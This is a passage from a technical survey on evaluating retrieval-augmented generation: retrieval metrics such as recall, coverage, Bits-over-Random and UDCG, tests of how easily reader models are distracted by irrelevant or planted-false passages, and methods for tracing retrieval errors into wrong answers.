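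Averaging recall by topic exposes failures on rare subjects. If 90 test questions about common illnesses have an average recall of 0.9 and 10 about rare ones have an average of 0.2, the average over all questions is 0.83. Averaging within each topic first and then across the two topics gives 0.55. Both figures are correct averages, one per question and the other per topic.

The worked case also shows why low recall and many distractors tend to occur together. Of the 80 passages the reader receives over the four questions, 61 are irrelevant, including all of those for B and D. Because k is fixed, each relevant passage the retriever misses leaves a place for an irrelevant one, often a hard distractor.

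Most of the irrelevant passages in this case come from the choice of k, though. Even a perfect retriever would have returned 55 of them, because B, C and D have 60 places to fill and only five relevant passages between them. A better retriever would improve the results for B and D, but only a smaller or variable k would remove most of the irrelevant text.

### When an answer needs several pieces of evidence

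A reader needs both birth dates to tell whether Abraham Lincoln was older than his wife. A retriever that finds only Lincoln's birth date still scores a hit, even though the passages do not answer the question.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measured how often a retriever finds all the facts a question needs, using 2,255 questions that each require two to four facts from different places. The top 10 passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all the facts for only 19%. With 25 passages, fewer than half of the questions had all their facts, and coverage was nearly complete only with 200. The 19% is an upper limit on the share of well-supported answers only if the annotators listed every source for each fact and every listed fact is necessary.

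A small demonstration in *AuditKIT* (2026) shows that two retrievers can have the same hit rate but differ widely in how many supporting passages they find. BM25 and TF-IDF, which both rely on shared words, each returned three passages for six questions with two supporting passages apiece. Both had a hit rate of 0.833, or five questions out of six, but BM25 had a recall of 0.750 and TF-IDF had 0.583. BM25 found both passages for four questions, while TF-IDF did so for only two. Six questions are too few to rank the retrievers, but the same discrepancy can occur with a test set of any size.

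One remedy is to count a success only when the retriever finds all the evidence a question needs. *Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (2026) calls the share of questions that meet this standard full support recall. Missing one item then lowers the score as much as missing all of them, as *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) notes of its own all-or-nothing score. Ordinary recall distinguishes near misses from complete failures, so it is best to use both measures.

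Both still depend on passage-level labels, which can be wrong about what a passage contains. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) broke 2,417 questions into 6,404 reasoning steps and judged only 49.1% of the steps answerable from the retrieved passages. In nearly half of the failures, recall would count the step as a success because the retriever had found the passage labelled as supporting evidence, even though its text lacked the fact the step required.

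### Counting facts instead of passages

Coverage metrics avoid this problem by checking which facts the retrieved text contains. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, introduced a framework called CRUX for requests that call for a long report. They began with 150 summaries that people had written of groups of news articles. From each summary, a language model wrote an open-ended request and a list of sub-questions that a good report should answer. The model then graded from 0 to 5 how well each passage answered each sub-question, and a grade of 3 or more counted as an answer. The coverage of a set of passages Z is

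Cov(Z) = (sub-questions that at least one passage in Z answers) / (all sub-questions).

A request about Lincoln's childhood might have four sub-questions, about his birth, parents, schooling and first job. Five passages that all describe his birth have a precision of 1 but a coverage of only 0.25. Two passages that together answer all four sub-questions have a coverage of 1, even if recall is low because the collection contains dozens of other relevant passages. Samuel, Yates and colleagues write in *CoverageBench* (2026) that high recall is sufficient for coverage but not necessary. In one of their tests, reordering the search results with a second model barely changed the relevance score (from 0.819 to 0.821) but reduced the share of subtopics covered in the top 20 results from 83.6% to 78.6%.

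Ju and colleagues also measured the coverage of the finished report, to compare what the retriever supplied with what the reader used. On one of their two datasets, a Llama reader with 8 billion parameters answered 26.7% of the sub-questions without any passages. With passages from real retrievers, its reports answered between 33.8% and 44.6%. With oracle retrieval, which supplied a small set of passages that together answered every sub-question, they answered 64.6%. Better retrieval could therefore add about 20 percentage points over the best real retriever, but the reader still left about a third of the sub-questions unanswered when it had all the necessary passages.

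To test whether coverage predicts the quality of reports, they drew 48 random sets of passages and compared how different metrics ranked them. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.68 between the coverage of the passages and the coverage of the reports, compared with 0.58 when the passages were ranked by recall. But when they compared complete retrieval systems that each returned 10 passages, coverage did better than recall on one dataset (0.71 against 0.66) and worse on the other (0.59 against 0.63).

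Coverage matters most for complex requests. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) ran 15 retrieval systems with several report-writing programs. They compared a standard relevance metric with a coverage metric that gives less credit to passages repeating facts from higher-ranked ones. For 19 detailed report requests, the coverage metric correlated with the share of key facts in the finished report at 0.26 to 0.56, depending on the program, while the relevance metric correlated at −0.02 to 0.14. For 55 short questions, the correlations were much closer, at 0.32 to 0.44 for coverage and 0.29 to 0.35 for relevance. A single good passage can often answer a short question, so gathering different facts matters less.

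Coverage does not fall when a retriever adds irrelevant text. Ju and colleagues therefore also measure density, which is the square root of the ratio of the retrieved passages' coverage per token to that of the oracle passages. A set of passages with half the oracle's coverage and the same length has a density of about 0.71. If the set has half the coverage and is twice as long, its density is 0.5. Density does not distinguish an irrelevant passage from a misleading one of the same length.

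### Correcting for chance

Recall cannot fall as k grows, because the top 40 passages include the top 20. A retriever that returns the entire collection has a recall of 1. A high recall or hit rate at a large k may therefore show only that the retriever returned many passages.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, compare the hit rate with what random selection would achieve. If a collection has N passages and R of them are relevant, the probability that k random passages include at least one relevant one is

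P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Their metric, Bits-over-Random, is

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand),

where P_obs is the observed hit rate. A score of 0 means that the retriever does no better than chance, and each additional bit means that it does twice as well. Once the hit rate has stopped rising, doubling k costs about one bit, because random selection becomes about twice as likely to succeed.

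Random selection would return an average of kR/N relevant passages. When this number reaches 3 to 5, random selection gets a hit 95 to 99% of the time, and even a perfect retriever scores less than 0.1 bits. The researchers demonstrated this on a collection of 11,314 newsgroup posts, counting all posts from the same newsgroup as relevant, an average of about 572. At k = 100, BM25 and a neural retriever both had a hit rate of 100% and a score of 0.01 bits. When a language model used the results to answer multiple-choice questions, increasing the number of posts from 10 to 100 lowered its accuracy from 66% to 50% with BM25 and from 68% to 58% with the neural retriever.

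That drop is weak evidence for the metric. The researchers tested only 50 questions per condition, and the longer prompts alone might have lowered accuracy. The near-zero score also applies only when the task is to find at least one relevant post. Under that criterion, a retriever that returned 60 relevant posts out of 100 would score almost the same as random selection, which would return about five relevant ones.

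At the other extreme, the logarithm can make large differences look small. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.84 million web passages, BM25 had a recall of 85.7% at k = 1,000 and the best neural system had 98.7%. Their scores differed by only 0.20 bits, although BM25 missed about eleven times as much. The researchers see diminishing returns from better retrievers here, but the improvement probably still matters to users whose questions fall in the 13-percentage-point gap.

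A version for recall divides the observed recall by k/N, the approximate recall of random selection. In the worked case, if the collection has 10,000 passages, a macro-recall of 0.35 is 175 times the random value of 0.002, or about 7.5 bits. This looks strong even though the retriever found nothing for two of the four questions. The correction helps judge whether k is too large for a small collection, but it doesn't replace recall.

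### Subtracting for misleading passages

These metrics don't measure whether an irrelevant passage misleads the reader. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were strongly distracting than when they were weakly distracting, although recall, precision and hit rate were identical.

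They proposed a metric called Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG). The reader first receives each passage p alone with the question q, and the utility of the passage is

u = R × (1 − P(no answer | q, p)),

where R is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for an irrelevant one, and P is the probability that the reader declines to answer. A relevant passage thus scores highly if the reader can use it, while an irrelevant one gets a large negative score if it tempts the reader to answer. The size of this negative score is the distracting effect that Amiraz and colleagues defined, which the next section examines. The score for all k passages is

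UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻ ),

where u⁺ stands for the positive utilities, u⁻ for the negative ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The researchers set γ to 1/3, so a misleading passage costs a third of what an equally strong relevant passage adds.

For example, suppose the reader is asked for Lincoln's birth year and would answer with a probability of 0.9 after the gold passage, 0.6 after the one about his son Robert, and 0.05 after the one about coral reefs. Together, the passages score σ(0.228) = 0.557. Replacing the passage about Robert with a second one like the coral passage raises the score to 0.572, while precision stays at one third. The difference is small because σ compresses every score into the range 0.42 to 0.73, so UDCG is more useful for ranking sets of passages than as a percentage.

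To test UDCG, the researchers drew ten sets of five passages for each question and ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers. They compared this ranking with each metric's ranking using Spearman's correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Averaged over 30 combinations of six models and five question sets, the correlation was 0.64 for UDCG, 0.58 for precision, 0.56 for hit rate and 0.54 for nDCG, a common metric that gives relevant passages less credit the lower they rank. The paper reports gains of up to 36%, but the average gain over nDCG is about 0.10, or 18%.

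Penalizing distracting passages accounts for less than half of UDCG's improvement over precision. On the Natural Questions set, precision had an average correlation of 0.55, UDCG without that penalty had 0.58, and the full metric had 0.61. The rest came from measuring how well the reader could use each relevant passage.

The order of the passages mattered very little. A version with separate weights for each position did almost no better, at 0.64. This supports the approach of *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), which scores the passages as an unordered set because the reader receives them all in one prompt.

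UDCG requires the reader's output probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide, and its scores apply only to the reader that produced them. The researchers told the readers to decline whenever the passages lacked the answer, and counted a correct answer from parametric knowledge as wrong. The correlations could differ for a system that lets the reader use that knowledge.

### Which metric to use

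Hit rate is a good starting point for questions that need a single fact, because one passage with the answer is enough and further copies add little. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), each public health question has exactly one target passage, so recall equals hit rate. Precision adds no information because it is the hit rate divided by k. To compare two retrievers with equal hit rates, a developer needs UDCG or a direct test of how their irrelevant passages affect the reader.

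For questions that need several pieces of evidence, the main metric should be the share of questions for which the retriever finds every piece. Macro-recall should accompany it to show how close the retriever came on the rest. If the budget allows, annotators should check whether the retrieved text contains the needed facts instead of relying on passage labels.

For long reports, coverage of sub-questions is the better choice, averaged so that each request counts equally. Density can be reported alongside it to show how much extra text came with the facts. Coverage works best for narrowing down candidate retrievers before testing them with the actual reader model. Samuel and colleagues found that retrieval scores predicted much less about report-writing programs that search repeatedly, since these programs can make up for a poor first search. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware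 Retrieval in RAG* (2026) likewise found that scores based on whether passages support the answer did not reliably predict answer quality on new topics.

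## Testing how easily a model is distracted

Retrieval metrics count the irrelevant passages that reach a language model, but how much harm those passages do depends on the model. To measure the harm, a developer has to run the model on the same questions several times, changing only the passages.

### The paired test

The basic test has four conditions: no passages, the gold passage alone, the gold passage with random passages, and the gold passage with hard distractors. For the question about Lincoln's birth year, the third condition might add the passage about coral reefs, and the fourth might add the one about his son Robert. A fifth condition, with hard distractors and no gold passage, is worth adding because retrievers often miss the gold passage.

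| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No passages, then gold only | How much the evidence adds to parametric knowledge |
| Gold only, then gold plus random | The cost of extra text on any subject |
| Gold plus random, then gold plus hard | The cost of resemblance to the question |
| No passages, then hard distractors only | How often distractors displace an answer the reader already had |

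The comparisons are valid only if everything else stays the same. The random and hard passages should match in number and length, and the gold passage should keep its position. The instruction should also be identical across conditions, and because one condition has no passages, it has to permit parametric knowledge. Developers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since refusals accounted for most of Gemma3-27B's drop in accuracy with irrelevant passages in Yeh and Li's experiment.

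Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) ran the three gold conditions in *MUDDLE* on 270 questions about long documents, such as financial reports and product manuals. As distractors, they added two or four whole documents of 10 to 40 pages each. To make the random and hard distractors comparable, they drew each question's random documents from the hard distractors of other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

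| Model | Gold only | 2 random | 2 hard | 4 random | 4 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding four hard distractors lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 percentage points, while adding four random documents lowered it by 1.5. Four hard distractors lowered grok-4.3's score by 6.2 points and barely changed gemini-3.5-flash's. These drops are small given that the prompts had more than tripled in length. The prompts with hard distractors were typically 6 to 11% longer than those with random documents, so length may explain part of the difference between their effects.

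With differences this small, developers need to look at individual questions as well as averages. The fall for gpt-5-mini is a net loss of 15 questions out of 270. Chance alone would produce such an imbalance about 0.4% of the time if the model had lost 20 questions and gained 5, but about 17% of the time if it had lost 60 and gained 45. Luo and colleagues report a probability of 0.8% for the actual fall, based on a single run per question.

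The test also requires a gold passage that actually contains the answer. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) took 74 questions that GPT-4o could answer unaided and added three Wikipedia passages meant to support the correct answer to each. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions wrong, compared with 57% when all three passages were deliberately false. A program picked the Wikipedia passages by word overlap, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some held incomplete evidence, so the supposedly clean condition probably contained many hard distractors.

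### Why the gold passage matters so much

Distractors do far more harm when the gold passage is missing. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 959 multiple-choice questions with three matched passages. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The gold passage gives that figure, a hard distractor truthfully gives the figure for 2016, and a counterfactual passage falsely gives the 2016 figure for 2015. Both misleading passages point to the same wrong answer.

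The test covered six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions that each model could answer unaided. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer that the passage supported.

| Misleading passage | Alone | With the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard distractor | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| Counterfactual | 75.4% | 21.0% |

The gold passage almost eliminates the effect of the hard distractor, presumably because the two do not conflict and only one fits the question. Without the gold passage, the models often failed to notice that the distractor did not fit. When Wang and colleagues asked directly whether a distractor applied to the question, the models correctly ruled out only 62.4% of the distractors. Even when a model had ruled out a distractor, it chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time if that distractor was its only passage. However, each passage made a single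 claim, and the models chose from a list of options without reasoning first, so the gold passage may help less with long documents.

Larger commercial models from 2025 also gave wrong answers to many questions they could answer unaided when they were given only irrelevant text. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tested models on the founding years of public companies. With irrelevant context, GPT-5 Mini got 36 to 48% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 15 to 66% wrong, depending on how accurate the model had been on that group of questions. Both models often got founding years wrong even without context, so they may have had little confidence in many of their correct answers.

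A reader model can look safer than it will be in use if the benchmark always includes the gold passage, and worse if the benchmark never includes it. Reporting the two results separately is more useful than averaging them.

### Scoring a single passage

The paired test measures average harm but doesn't identify which passages cause it. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz and colleagues give the reader a question q and one irrelevant passage p, with an instruction to answer from the passage or to output NO-RESPONSE if it lacks the answer. The passage's distracting effect, which UDCG uses as a penalty, is

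DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

The score is cheap to compute because the model only has to process the prompt once and doesn't have to write an answer.

One question in the study asks which film features Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor says that people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distractor scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on three models with 3 billion parameters. When one of them, Falcon-3-3B, received the gold passage followed by the distractor, it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

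Amiraz and colleagues tested the score by pairing distractors with a gold passage, in both orders. Passages that scored below 0.2 lowered the accuracy of seven models by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and passages that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. A score measured on a passage alone therefore helps predict how much that passage will lower accuracy when good evidence is also present. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, still lost 5.9 points with the high-scoring passages.

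The score has some important limits:

- It measures whether the reader tries to answer, so a reader that ignores the passage and correctly answers 1809 from parametric knowledge also gets a high score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it only to rank passages for the same question.
- It gives a low score to a passage that makes the reader refuse a question it could have answered. The random passages that made Gemma3-27B refuse nearly every question would count as harmless here.
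- It considers each passage alone, so it misses the effects of combinations, and like UDCG it needs the reader's output probabilities.

Models agree moderately well on which passages are distracting. Rank correlations between pairs of the seven models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 and averaged 0.62. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the distracting effect is an intrinsic property of the passage and depends little on the model. That conclusion seems too strong, since a correlation of 0.62 leaves more than half of the variation in ranks unexplained. The passage about the misconception, which scored at least 0.97 on the three smallest models, scored 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. A developer could reasonably use one model's scores to find candidates for a test set, but should measure the harm on the model that will be deployed.

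Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting, and their average distraction score fell steadily down the ranking. Adding a reranker, a second model that rescores and reorders the initial results, made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more distracting, as a stronger retriever does. However, these averages leave out the relevant passages, which a reranker also moves up, so they do not show that reranking makes answers worse.

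Search also produced harder distractors than most artificial methods. Amiraz and colleagues compared eight ways of finding or writing a distractor for each question. Search with a reranker gave the most distracting passage for 52% of questions, counting ties. Passages that a language model had written on a related topic, such as the one about Robert Lincoln, were the most distracting for only 12%. A test set that contains only these model-written passages may underestimate how easily a model is distracted.

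### The 80% drop in NoisyBench

Other model-written distractors have hurt performance much more. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) introduced NoisyBench, which adds irrelevant text to 11 existing datasets. Three test RAG, and the others test reasoning, tool use and alignment (for example, whether a model gives socially biased answers). The added text is a random document, a random chat history or a hard distractor that a language model wrote for that question. The researchers filtered out text that could help with the task and kept 2,766 examples per condition.

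They tested seven reasoning models, all from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with random chats and 38.3% with hard distractors. The largest fall was 80.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard distractors. The paper's headline claim of drops of up to 80% comes from this result.

These averages are harmonic means. The harmonic mean of n scores is

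H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ),

so a score close to zero makes one term very large and pulls the whole average down. On a set of customer-service tasks for a shop, the DeepSeek model scored 10.2 without added text and 0.8 with hard distractors. The term 1/0.8 alone makes up 72% of the sum for the second condition. Without this dataset, the harmonic mean would fall by 51%. The table compares both kinds of average, with the arithmetic means calculated from the paper's scores.

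| Model | Average | No added text | Hard distractors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harmonic | 77.8 | 48.0 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arithmetic | 80.2 | 57.0 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Harmonic | 32.4 | 6.3 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Arithmetic | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% |

A fall of 45% is still severe, but it describes a small model that was already weak on several of the tasks.

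The drop in each model's score also varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. On MultihopRAG, whose questions need evidence from several documents, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84 to 33 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77 to 72. On SealQA, another RAG dataset, Gemini's score hardly changed (65.6 to 64.0), while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 60.4 to 37.6. A developer could not predict either model's result on a new collection from its overall average. It is also unclear how often a real search would return anything like these distractors, because a model wrote each one after being given the question.

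Lee and colleagues' claim that random text alone makes models misaligned should be treated with caution, because their own results show that the low scores they cite as evidence came from tests with hard distractors. On the social-bias test, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

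### Longer reasoning and agents

Lee and colleagues found little sign that reasoning models discard irrelevant text in the intermediate steps they write before answering. They divided their examples into five groups by how closely the added text resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, the models wrote more and answered less accurately. Adding longer text did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were not writing more just because they had more to read.

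The researchers describe this as more computation giving worse results. The same pattern would appear if a similar distractor made the problem harder, so that the model reasoned longer and failed more often. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep the distractor fixed and vary how long the model could reason.

A later test, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), found no general weakness in reasoning models. It gave open models logic problems with a four-step solution and mixed the necessary rules with irrelevant ones. Most models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules. The reasoning model phi-4-reasoning-plus got every problem right even with 128, while another, deepseek-r1:14b, fell to 65% with 64. Resistance to distractors depended more on the particular model than on its size or whether it was a reasoning model. Irrelevant rules in a logic problem may be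 easier to ignore than a passage that seems to answer the question.

The evidence of added risk is more consistent for agents. Lee and colleagues gave their models tools such as a retriever and a calculator and let them plan several steps. These agents did better than the plain models on the clean tasks but worse with each of the three kinds of added text. The researchers suggest that an agent carries a mistaken idea from a distractor into later steps and makes more searches based on it.

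Zhou and colleagues tested models with passages that contained a planted falsehood. Even when the instruction allowed models to override the documents, four search agents trained with reinforcement learning adopted the falsehood in 36 to 40% of cases, compared with 22 to 28% for ordinary open models. Live search was off, so repeated searching cannot explain the difference. The agents' training may have taught them to trust documents, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

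### Results with ordinary search results

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, used the passages that two ordinary retrievers returned from Wikipedia, without adding or rewriting anything. They asked 11 models 1,500 questions and supplied between 5 and 100 passages in three different orders. Let f(q, k, o) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly with k passages in order o, and 0 otherwise, and let f(q, 0) be the result without passages. They defined three metrics:

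- The no-degradation rate is the share of runs in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0), so that retrieval did no harm.
- Retrieval size robustness is the share of runs in which the answer with k passages is at least as good as with every smaller number of passages tested, not counting zero.
- Retrieval order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of f across the three orders.

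All 11 models scored above 80% on every metric, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, average accuracy generally rose with the number of passages. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the contrast with NoisyBench does not come from newer models being more robust.

The results were milder partly because the retrieved text usually contained the answer. Adding passages could bring more evidence as well as more distractors, whereas the text added in NoisyBench could only be useless or harmful. The distractors were not necessarily weaker, since Cao and colleagues suspect that real retrievers return harder distractors than artificial tests use, which fits what Amiraz and colleagues found.

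The metrics also make the results look milder. A question that the model gets wrong unaided cannot get any worse, so it always counts as a success in the no-degradation rate. If a is the model's unaided accuracy and l is the share of its correct answers that retrieval spoils, then

no-degradation rate = 1 − a × l.

Suppose retrieval causes two models to get wrong 20% of the questions they can answer unaided. A model that can answer 30% unaided would lose 6% of all questions, for a rate of 94%. One that can answer 70% would lose 14%, for a rate of 86%. This helps explain why larger models, which answer more questions correctly unaided, often had lower rates than smaller ones. Mistral-Large lost about 14% of all questions. If it could answer 60% unaided, retrieval would have spoiled about 23% of its correct answers.

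Order robustness has a similar weakness, because a model that is wrong in all three orders gets a perfect score. If one order gives a different result from the other two, σ is 0.47 and the score for that question is 0.06. An overall score of 90% therefore means order changed the result in about 11% of cases.

The averages conceal many gains and losses on individual questions. Mistral-Large was more accurate than o3-mini without passages, but adding them lowered its accuracy and put it behind o3-mini. Cao and colleagues estimate that each of the two models would gain about 12 percentage points if retrieval never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A model can therefore have a high robustness score and still make many avoidable errors.

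Zhou and colleagues tested more recent models, but only with counterfactual passages. When allowed to override the documents, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted falsehood in 7.8 to 9.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2.8 to 8.4%. The three models that Luo and colleagues tested are the newest commercial ones with results on hard distractors. None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, although Wang and colleagues used both to check their questions.

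### Whether a model uses every passage

Softmax gives every token some weight, so a passage can enter the reader's calculation without affecting the answer. The simplest way to test a passage's effect is to remove it, run the reader again and compare the results. This is the two-run comparison that defines over-reliance, applied to one question at a time. If the probability of the correct answer falls without the passage, the passage helped, and if it rises, the passage distracted the reader. Testing each of ten passages takes eleven runs, including one with all ten present. Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and shifts the passages after it, so replacing it with neutral text of the same length gives a cleaner comparison.

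Such tests usually find that some parts of the context influence the answer more than others. In *ConSens* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o answer questions from three retrieved abstracts, one of which was the source of the question. They scored how strongly the answer depended on different parts of the context. The average score was 0.77 with the source abstract included and 0.06 without it. The two ranges of scores overlapped, so the method is less reliable for a single answer than for an average.

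In *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026) used information theory to score how much each document influenced a model's answer. When they planted a malicious document among the others, it scored highest in 86% of cases. They also generated new answers from only the top-ranked documents. These were closer to the original answers than answers generated from the remaining documents, so a few documents accounted for much of the content.

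Removing one passage at a time can miss shared influence, though. Suppose two passages both give Lincoln's birth year as 1809 and the reader does not otherwise know it. If the developer removes either one, the reader still answers 1809 from the other, so each appears to have no influence. Removing both would leave the reader without an answer. *CUE-R* (2026) reports this pattern in an experiment with two supporting passages, where removing both did far more damage than removing either one. Testing every combination would reveal all such cases, but ten passages have 1,024 combinations. A practical compromise is to remove passages in groups, such as all those that state the same fact.

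Citations seem to offer an easier way to check which retrieved pages a model uses, and they also suggest selective use. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from commercial search systems in March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three to four of them (the median was five). Google's Gemini models visited a median of four pages but gave no clickable citation in 92% of their answers. The logs for OpenAI's GPT-4o models listed almost the same pages as the answers cited, which the paper attributes to OpenAI leaving other pages out of the logs.

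Small open models also cite unevenly. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to cite their sources for biomedical questions with about five documents each. The first two documents received 81.8% of the citations, about twice what they would have received if citations had been spread evenly. The models also had trouble identifying their evidence. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right text from them.

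However, a reader's citations may not match the passages that influenced its answer. It might cite the gold passage about Lincoln's birth even though it would have answered 1809 without it. The passage about Robert might cause the answer 1843 without being cited. Pages that Gemini and Sonar visited but did not cite could likewise have affected their answers. To test for this, a developer can remove all the uncited passages and run the reader again. If the answers often change, the citations are leaving out passages that influenced them.

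A model uses every passage in its calculation, but a few passages usually have most of the influence on its answer, and an irrelevant passage can be one of them.

The order of the passages also affects how easily a model is distracted. Wang and colleagues found that, with the passages after the question, a counterfactual passage misled models in 38.1% of cases when it came before the gold passage, but in only 3.9% when it came after. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the highest-ranked passage first, while the other nine models did best with it last, closest to the question. The position of a falsehood within a passage matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia test, when the instruction put the documents first, the planted falsehood misled the 15 models in an average of 37.0% of cases near the end of the passage, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the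 middle. Because the best order differs between models, a distraction test should run each question in at least two orders and report the results for each.

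## Tracing retrieval errors into wrong answers

A wrong answer can come from the retriever missing the evidence, from the reader misusing it, or from both. To tell these apart, a developer has to follow individual questions through the whole system.

### Four kinds of failure

In the table below, the user asks when Lincoln was born. In the last row, the user also asks about his wife.

| Failure | Evidence in the prompt | Example |
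|---|---|---|
| Guess from a distractor | Missing | The reader sees only the passage about Robert and answers 1843 |
| Needless refusal | Missing | The reader sees only that passage and declines, although it answers 1809 unaided |
| Wrong passage used | Present | The reader sees the gold passage and the one about Robert, and answers 1843 |
| Incomplete answer | Partly present | The reader sees only Lincoln's birth date and leaves out his wife's |

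Fasolino reports a case of needless refusal. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the reader answered "San Francisco 49ers" with no passages and "Not enough information" with the retrieved ones. It failed eight questions through such refusals, and the retriever had missed the evidence for all eight. As a result, accuracy was about six percentage points lower with ordinary retrieval than with no passages.

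Partial evidence can also lead to an answer that looks complete but is wrong. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), researchers tested questions whose answers are figures that depend on the terms of a credit agreement. Accuracy was 75.5% when the prompt contained the whole agreement and 72.9% when it contained eight retrieved excerpts. The researchers read the errors and attributed the drop mainly to missing or incomplete excerpts.

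Researchers disagree about whether a refusal is a failure when the evidence is missing. *ERA* (2026), a method for training reader models, counts a refusal as a failure if the model could have answered from parametric knowledge. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) counts it as correct even then. *ERA*'s rule suits a general assistant, while *The RAT*'s suits a system whose users need to check every answer against a source.

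### Sorting a log of failures

A developer can sort logged failures into these four kinds with five checks:

1. Confirm that the answer is really wrong, because strict graders reject correct answers that use different wording.
2. Look for the necessary facts in the final prompt, and record whether all, some or none of them are there.
3. Record whether the reader answered or declined.
4. Ask the question again with no passages and an instruction that allows parametric knowledge.
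5. If the reader gave a wrong answer, remove the passage that seems to have suggested it and run the reader again.

The second check has to use the prompt because software can drop evidence after the retriever has found it, for example to keep the prompt short. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure. The fourth check separates needless refusals from sensible ones. The fifth shows whether the error came from a distractor or from the reader model's own memory.

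Some failures fit none of the four kinds. A reader model may refuse to answer even though the evidence is in the prompt, or give a wrong answer that has no basis in any passage. These failures need a separate group because removing distractors won't fix them.

The order of the checks affects which component gets the blame. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a diagnostic tool, assigns each wrong answer a single main cause and checks the retriever before the reader. It considers retrieval successful if the reader received at least 70% of the evidence, since systems often answer correctly with that much. If the answer is wrong because of the evidence still missing, the tool therefore attributes the error to the reader. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) found in *When Failures Propagate* that when a system searches repeatedly, its log may not show which search went wrong.

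Using a language model to do the sorting saves work but introduces new errors. When von Däniken and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade results on HotpotQA, it marked the evidence as present in 17 to 19% of the cases where it was missing. It also accepted 32 to 43% of the answers that the reference grading marked wrong, though some of these were probably correct, because the reference grading required an exact match. Adding 5,000 automatic labels to 200 reliable ones hardly improved the estimates, so a few hundred questions checked by hand are more useful than thousands of unchecked automatic labels. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of faulty responses, labelled by type of error, that can be used for practice.

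### Calculating accuracy from recall

Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever finds all the necessary evidence. Let a₁ be the reader's accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Every question belongs to one group or the other, so

accuracy = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀.

If each question has exactly one gold passage, r equals macro-recall. If questions need several passages, r is the share of questions for which the retriever finds all of them, and questions for which it finds only some of them fall into the second group.

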